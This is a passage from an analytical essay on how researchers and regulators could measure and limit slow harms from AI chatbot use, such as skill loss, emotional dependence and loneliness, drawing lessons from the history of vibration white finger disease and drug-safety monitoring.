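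A study of 7,600 people is feasible, since the British postal survey of white fingers was larger. Bias is a bigger problem than cost. If people who were already depressed were slightly more likely to take up chatbots, that alone could produce a two-point gap, and a larger study would only measure it more precisely. If vibration didn't explain the stone workers' results, some other difference between the groups would have to account for a gap of 26 points. Research on AI therefore needs randomised trials far more than research on vibration did.

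### Agreeing on what counts as a case

A case of skill loss could be someone whose performance without AI has fallen below their own earlier level by more than ordinary variation would explain. Hospitals could apply this definition to colonoscopy now, because they already record how often each doctor finds adenomas. A doctor's rate varies a good deal by chance, so hospitals would need several hundred examinations per doctor.

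Psychological harms are harder to define. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* uses "AI psychosis" as a way of understanding how chatbots might trigger or worsen psychosis in vulnerable people, not as a new diagnosis. That seems wise, because a patient with delusions needs much the same care whether or not a chatbot encouraged the delusions. But without an agreed definition, hospitals cannot compare their case numbers. Šucha proposes to solve this with existing tests of attention, emotional control and other capacities, which governments could add to surveys they already run.

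*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible definition of early dependence. The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to create five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned one to each person. Participants rated how much they liked the model after each conversation and reported weekly how sad they felt when conversations ended. Over the study, 23 per cent of participants grew sadder about parting from the model while liking it less, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of dependence.

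For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, that implies rates of about 25 per cent with the warm version and 21 per cent with the cold one. The relative risk is then 1.2 and the probability of causation 17 per cent, the same as in the invented example. The rate was about 27 per cent among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, compared with 18 per cent among those who discussed politics with a cold one. Even for that comparison, the probability of causation is only about a third.

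Nobody has shown that people with this pattern later come to harm, so it is closer to tingling fingers than to white ones. It could still serve as a provisional definition, as Taylor and Pelmear's scale did before specialists revised it. Researchers should also report results under several definitions, since wording greatly affected the count of white fingers.

### Finding people who do not use AI

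A control group is still possible. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and only 3 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

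Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI. There was no significant effect on mood or general well-being. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

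The participants knew how long they had given up AI, and those who had gone two weeks without it may have expected to feel better. The later result is also less reliable than the first, because 76 per cent of the two-week group answered the final survey but only 66 per cent of the others did. Still, random assignment rules out the explanation that lonelier people chose to use more AI.

Trials like this could work now for effects that appear and fade quickly. They are less suitable for lasting harms, because people who stop using AI are not equivalent to people who never used it. The forestry workers at Thetford did not recover their sense of touch even after years of using better saws, and a worker who has lost a skill may not regain it in two weeks without AI.

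To study lasting effects, researchers need people who have used little or no AI. In a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 43 per cent did not use generative AI for any personal purpose. But 73 per cent of people without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 per cent of those with a degree. Education affects health in many other ways, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would be misleading. There may also be fewer non-users every year, so it would be worth recruiting them soon.

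### Hours are a poor dose

Vibration researchers combine the strength of a tool's vibration and the time of use into one figure, A(8). Hours of use alone would probably not be an adequate equivalent for AI, because an hour spent on spreadsheets is unlikely to affect someone in the same way as an hour discussing a divorce. The effects may also differ between two students who use a chatbot for the same amount of time if one copies answers and the other asks for explanations.

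The trial by Zhao and colleagues supports this objection. People became less lonely without AI, and the size of the drop did not depend on how much time they said they spent on it each day. The drop was larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. This may mean that exposure builds up over the years, but people who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to measuring strength, because they controlled how warm the model was. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version and lower with the warmest one, which may have put people off. Under a formula like A(8), stronger exposure always counts as worse, so the warmest version would have ranked as the riskiest. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from their neutral version to the one that produced the most attachment.

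Vibration researchers have also had trouble estimating hours of exposure. *Exposure-response relation for vibration-induced white finger* (Scholz, Brammer and Marburg, 2026) examines whether models of the disease disagree because researchers estimated daily tool time in different ways. Inspectors use A(8) despite such problems, but it rests on evidence that more vibration causes more disease. There is no similar evidence that more exposure to AI in general causes more harm.

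Šucha suggests describing AI exposure by its frequency, duration and intensity, the variety of systems used, and the user's stage of life. The list is sensible, but nobody knows how to combine the five into a single number. Inventing a formula now would be a mistake, because the frequency weighting for vibration became very hard to change once laws depended on it. Researchers could instead record the raw facts, including the time, the purpose, the version of the model, and whether it did the task or helped the person do it. Later researchers could try different formulas on the same data.

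### Checking the same people again

Regular checks are possible now, but people drop out. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters and other companions. Only 439 answered again about a year later. In that second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively tended to spend less time with other people and to have lower well-being. But the researchers measured all three at the same time, so unhappy people may have turned to chatbots because they had little company. How people used chatbots at the first survey did not directly predict their well-being at the second.

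The missing 743 people could change any estimate of harm. Suppose that 20 per cent of those who returned had got worse. The overall rate would be 14 per cent if 10 per cent of those who did not return had got worse, and 33 per cent if 40 per cent of them had. Researchers can adjust for dropout, but they have to make assumptions about people they did not see. Taylor's forestry study was more reliable because nearly all the sawyers stayed in the area.

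A more serious objection is that AI models also change between checks, so the harm that researchers find may come from a model nobody uses any more. But frequent changes can help researchers. If a company makes its chatbot warmer in March, researchers can compare the same users before and after, much as Taylor learned from the change of saws. They can also study features that persist across versions, such as a tendency to give complete answers instead of hints. For AI in health care, *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends repeating tests at set intervals. If a system that changes cannot be monitored, its licence could expire after a short time unless it passes new tests. That could work for a hospital's diagnostic software, but each test would come too early to detect a harm that takes ten years to appear.

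Monitoring also threatens privacy. Chat logs can reveal an illness, an affair or a plan to leave a job, and people may stop asking for help if they think someone is watching. Researchers can reduce this risk by collecting less. Zhao and colleagues asked participants in their final survey to share records of how long they used ChatGPT and how many messages they sent, and 326 of 442 agreed. Such records would give a rough measure of exposure but would not show what people talked about. Parikh and colleagues call for ways to give researchers access to company data without compromising users' privacy. Participation should be voluntary, even though volunteers may be unrepresentative.

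Workplaces are probably the best place to start. *Working Well with AI* argues that few organisations are thinking about AI's long-term effect on their workers' skills. It discusses a Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University study of how office workers think when using AI, but that study did not test whether their skills declined over time. An employer could check for this by having staff do a short task without AI every year. But if staff could lose their jobs over a poor result, they would have the same reason to avoid the test as workers who hide numb fingers. An outside occupational health service could give each worker their own result and tell the employer only how the group had done.

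### Changing the product

Changing the product is the part of the vibration model that would transfer best to AI. Developers could change features that seem risky before anyone has settled how much harm they do, as the Forestry Commission did with its saws.

In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions of a model increased people's attachment and their wish for AI companionship in future, but people did not find them more helpful than cold versions. The warm versions were initially 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. A company could therefore make a chatbot less warm without making it less useful, and users might mind the change less over time.

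Companies may be reluctant to make their models less warm, because they usually train them on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. It is also unclear how much good the change would do. After four weeks, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health, and about 16 per cent of people felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest version, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. The case for changing saws was much stronger, because nearly all the sawyers at one forest had white fingers. But a change of software is easier to reverse.

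For learning, the equivalent would be a tutor that gives hints instead of answers. In the high-school mathematics trial, such a tutor largely avoided the loss of learning. Badawi and Dolatabadi (2026, *When AI helps too much*) are working on ways to measure whether a model takes over thinking that users could do for themselves. Like a vibration measurement on a saw handle, such a test would rate the product rather than the person. Someone would then have to check that products with worse ratings do more harm, which was done late for the vibration weighting.

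Sadowski distinguishes changes to software, which developers have to make, from changes to work, which employers can make. He points out that software companies respond to what buyers ask for. A school system or hospital group that buys thousands of licences could require a hints-only mode, much as the Forestry Commission asked for saws that shook less. Sadowski suggests not using an AI system if it does no better than people or simpler software.

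### Could there be an exposure limit?

Few people would accept a legal limit on how long they may use AI, and a strict limit could make people worse off if moderate use is beneficial, as Parikh and colleagues think possible. Reducing vibration is always good for a worker's health because vibration only harms his hands, but AI can help and harm the same person. A chatbot might comfort someone tonight and, over a year, reduce the time they spend with friends who would have comforted them better. Studies would have to measure benefits and harms in the same people before anyone could set a sensible limit.

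A limit could also restrict expression, and Bogen recognises this as a difference between AI and industrial chemicals. People use chatbots to find information and to write, so a government that limited their hours of use would also limit what they could read and say. Design rules would be less intrusive but would not avoid the problem entirely, since a rule about how warmly a chatbot may speak is also a rule about what it says. Employers and schools have more freedom to set limits, because they already decide which tools people use for work or study.

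The right limit would also depend on how harm changes with dose. Suppose four hours a day of some kind of AI use causes two extra cases per 100 people. If harm is proportional to time, half an hour a day causes 0.25 extra cases per 100, or 2,500 per million. If there is no harm below one hour, it causes none. A study of heavy users could not show which assumption is right. Bogen describes a similar dispute over radiation, in which regulators have long assumed that even the smallest dose carries some risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to reconsider that assumption, and Bogen points out that the order cited no supporting evidence.

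Bogen's main proposal is to separate *risk assessment*, which means estimating how large a harm is and how sure we are of it, from *risk management*, which means deciding what to do about it. The distinction comes from a 1983 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which divided assessment into four steps: identifying a hazard, finding how harm varies with dose, measuring people's exposure and estimating the overall risk. When officials mix assessment with management, they may adjust the science to suit a policy or present a political choice as a scientific result. Bogen sees this danger when an AI company declares a model fit for release based on tests it chose itself.

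The history of vibration disease supports the proposal. ISO estimated how many years it would take for a tenth of an exposed group to develop white finger, and left governments to decide how much disease was acceptable. In 1975, by contrast, the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council combined doubts about diagnosis with a judgement that the disease was mostly a temporary inconvenience, so readers could not easily tell whether better evidence would have changed its mind.

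The separation can never be complete, because scientists have to make assumptions where evidence is missing, and some assumptions are more cautious than others. Bogen also reports the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's objection that ever more refined calculations could become a permanent excuse for delay. The Council's long wait for an objective test supports his objection. A regulator could deal with both problems by publishing estimates under several assumptions and setting a deadline for officials to decide.

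At present no one could justify a particular limit on hours of AI use. A version of the exposure action value is more realistic. A company might offer a confidential questionnaire to anyone who uses its chatbot for several hours every day, without cutting off their access. The threshold would be a guess, but a wrong guess would only waste a few minutes of the user's time.

### Who would be paid?

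Individual compensation is the part of the vibration model least likely to work for a slow and common harm. With a probability of causation of 17 per cent, no one could show that AI was more likely than not to have caused their problem. Under the Council's doubling rule, all 120,000 affected people in every million users would therefore be ineligible, including the 20,000 whom AI had harmed.

Suppose each case costs the person £6,000. AI would then have caused £120 million of harm per million users (20,000 × £6,000), but paying all 120,000 people in full would cost £720 million, six times that amount. A scheme could instead pay each person a sixth of their loss, or £1,000. The total would be right, but the 20,000 people AI had harmed would receive too little, and the other 100,000 would receive money for a loss AI had not caused.

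Bogen suggests learning from lawsuits over toxic substances, in which courts have had to decide when to presume a cause and which side must prove its case. She also mentions Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up contaminated sites. Presuming a cause might work for AI if researchers found a group with a much higher relative risk, such as teenagers who used one app for hours every night. For a small risk spread across many users, a levy on AI companies would make more sense. It could pay for retraining or mental health care that anyone could use without proving what had caused their problem. But the government would need an estimate of the total harm to set the levy fairly.

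### Would drug-safety monitoring be a better model?

Monitoring medicines is an obvious alternative, and governments already do it on a large scale. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) describes the usual cycle. Officials collect and analyse reports on medicines in use, experts assess them and decide whether to act, and officials announce the decision and monitor its effects. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a similar public register where users, relatives and health workers could report harm from chatbots. It also calls for chatbots to be evaluated before public release, and for independent researchers to test widely used ones in trials large enough to detect harm. This would be better than waiting for injuries, although a trial before release would miss a harm that takes years to develop.

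Someone would also have to run the system. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments should take the lead, because the civil society groups that do most of this monitoring have limited capacity and companies have little incentive to share what they know. Large vibration studies likewise usually depended on public money.

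Medicines are in some ways easier to monitor than chatbots. Every tablet of a given medicine contains the same dose, while a chatbot adapts to each person, so two people who use it for an hour a day may have very different experiences. A person's tablets also seldom affect anyone else, but their chatbot use may affect their friends.

Voluntary reports can also miss problems. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) warns that doctors may report too few problems and that regulators may notice patterns late, as happens with medicines. Even conscientious doctors might not report a small increase in a common problem. If a doctor has 50 patients who use chatbots heavily and the prevalence of depression among them rises from 10 to 12 per cent, she will see six cases instead of five. She has no reason to suspect chatbots, and perhaps none of the six patients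 will mention them.

A register would work much better for rare and striking harms. Suppose a chatbot raises the yearly rate of one kind of delusion from one to three in 100,000 users. A study of 3,800 users would probably contain no cases. Among 100 million users, there would be 3,000 cases a year instead of 1,000. If doctors or relatives reported only 5 per cent of them, investigators would have 150 to examine.
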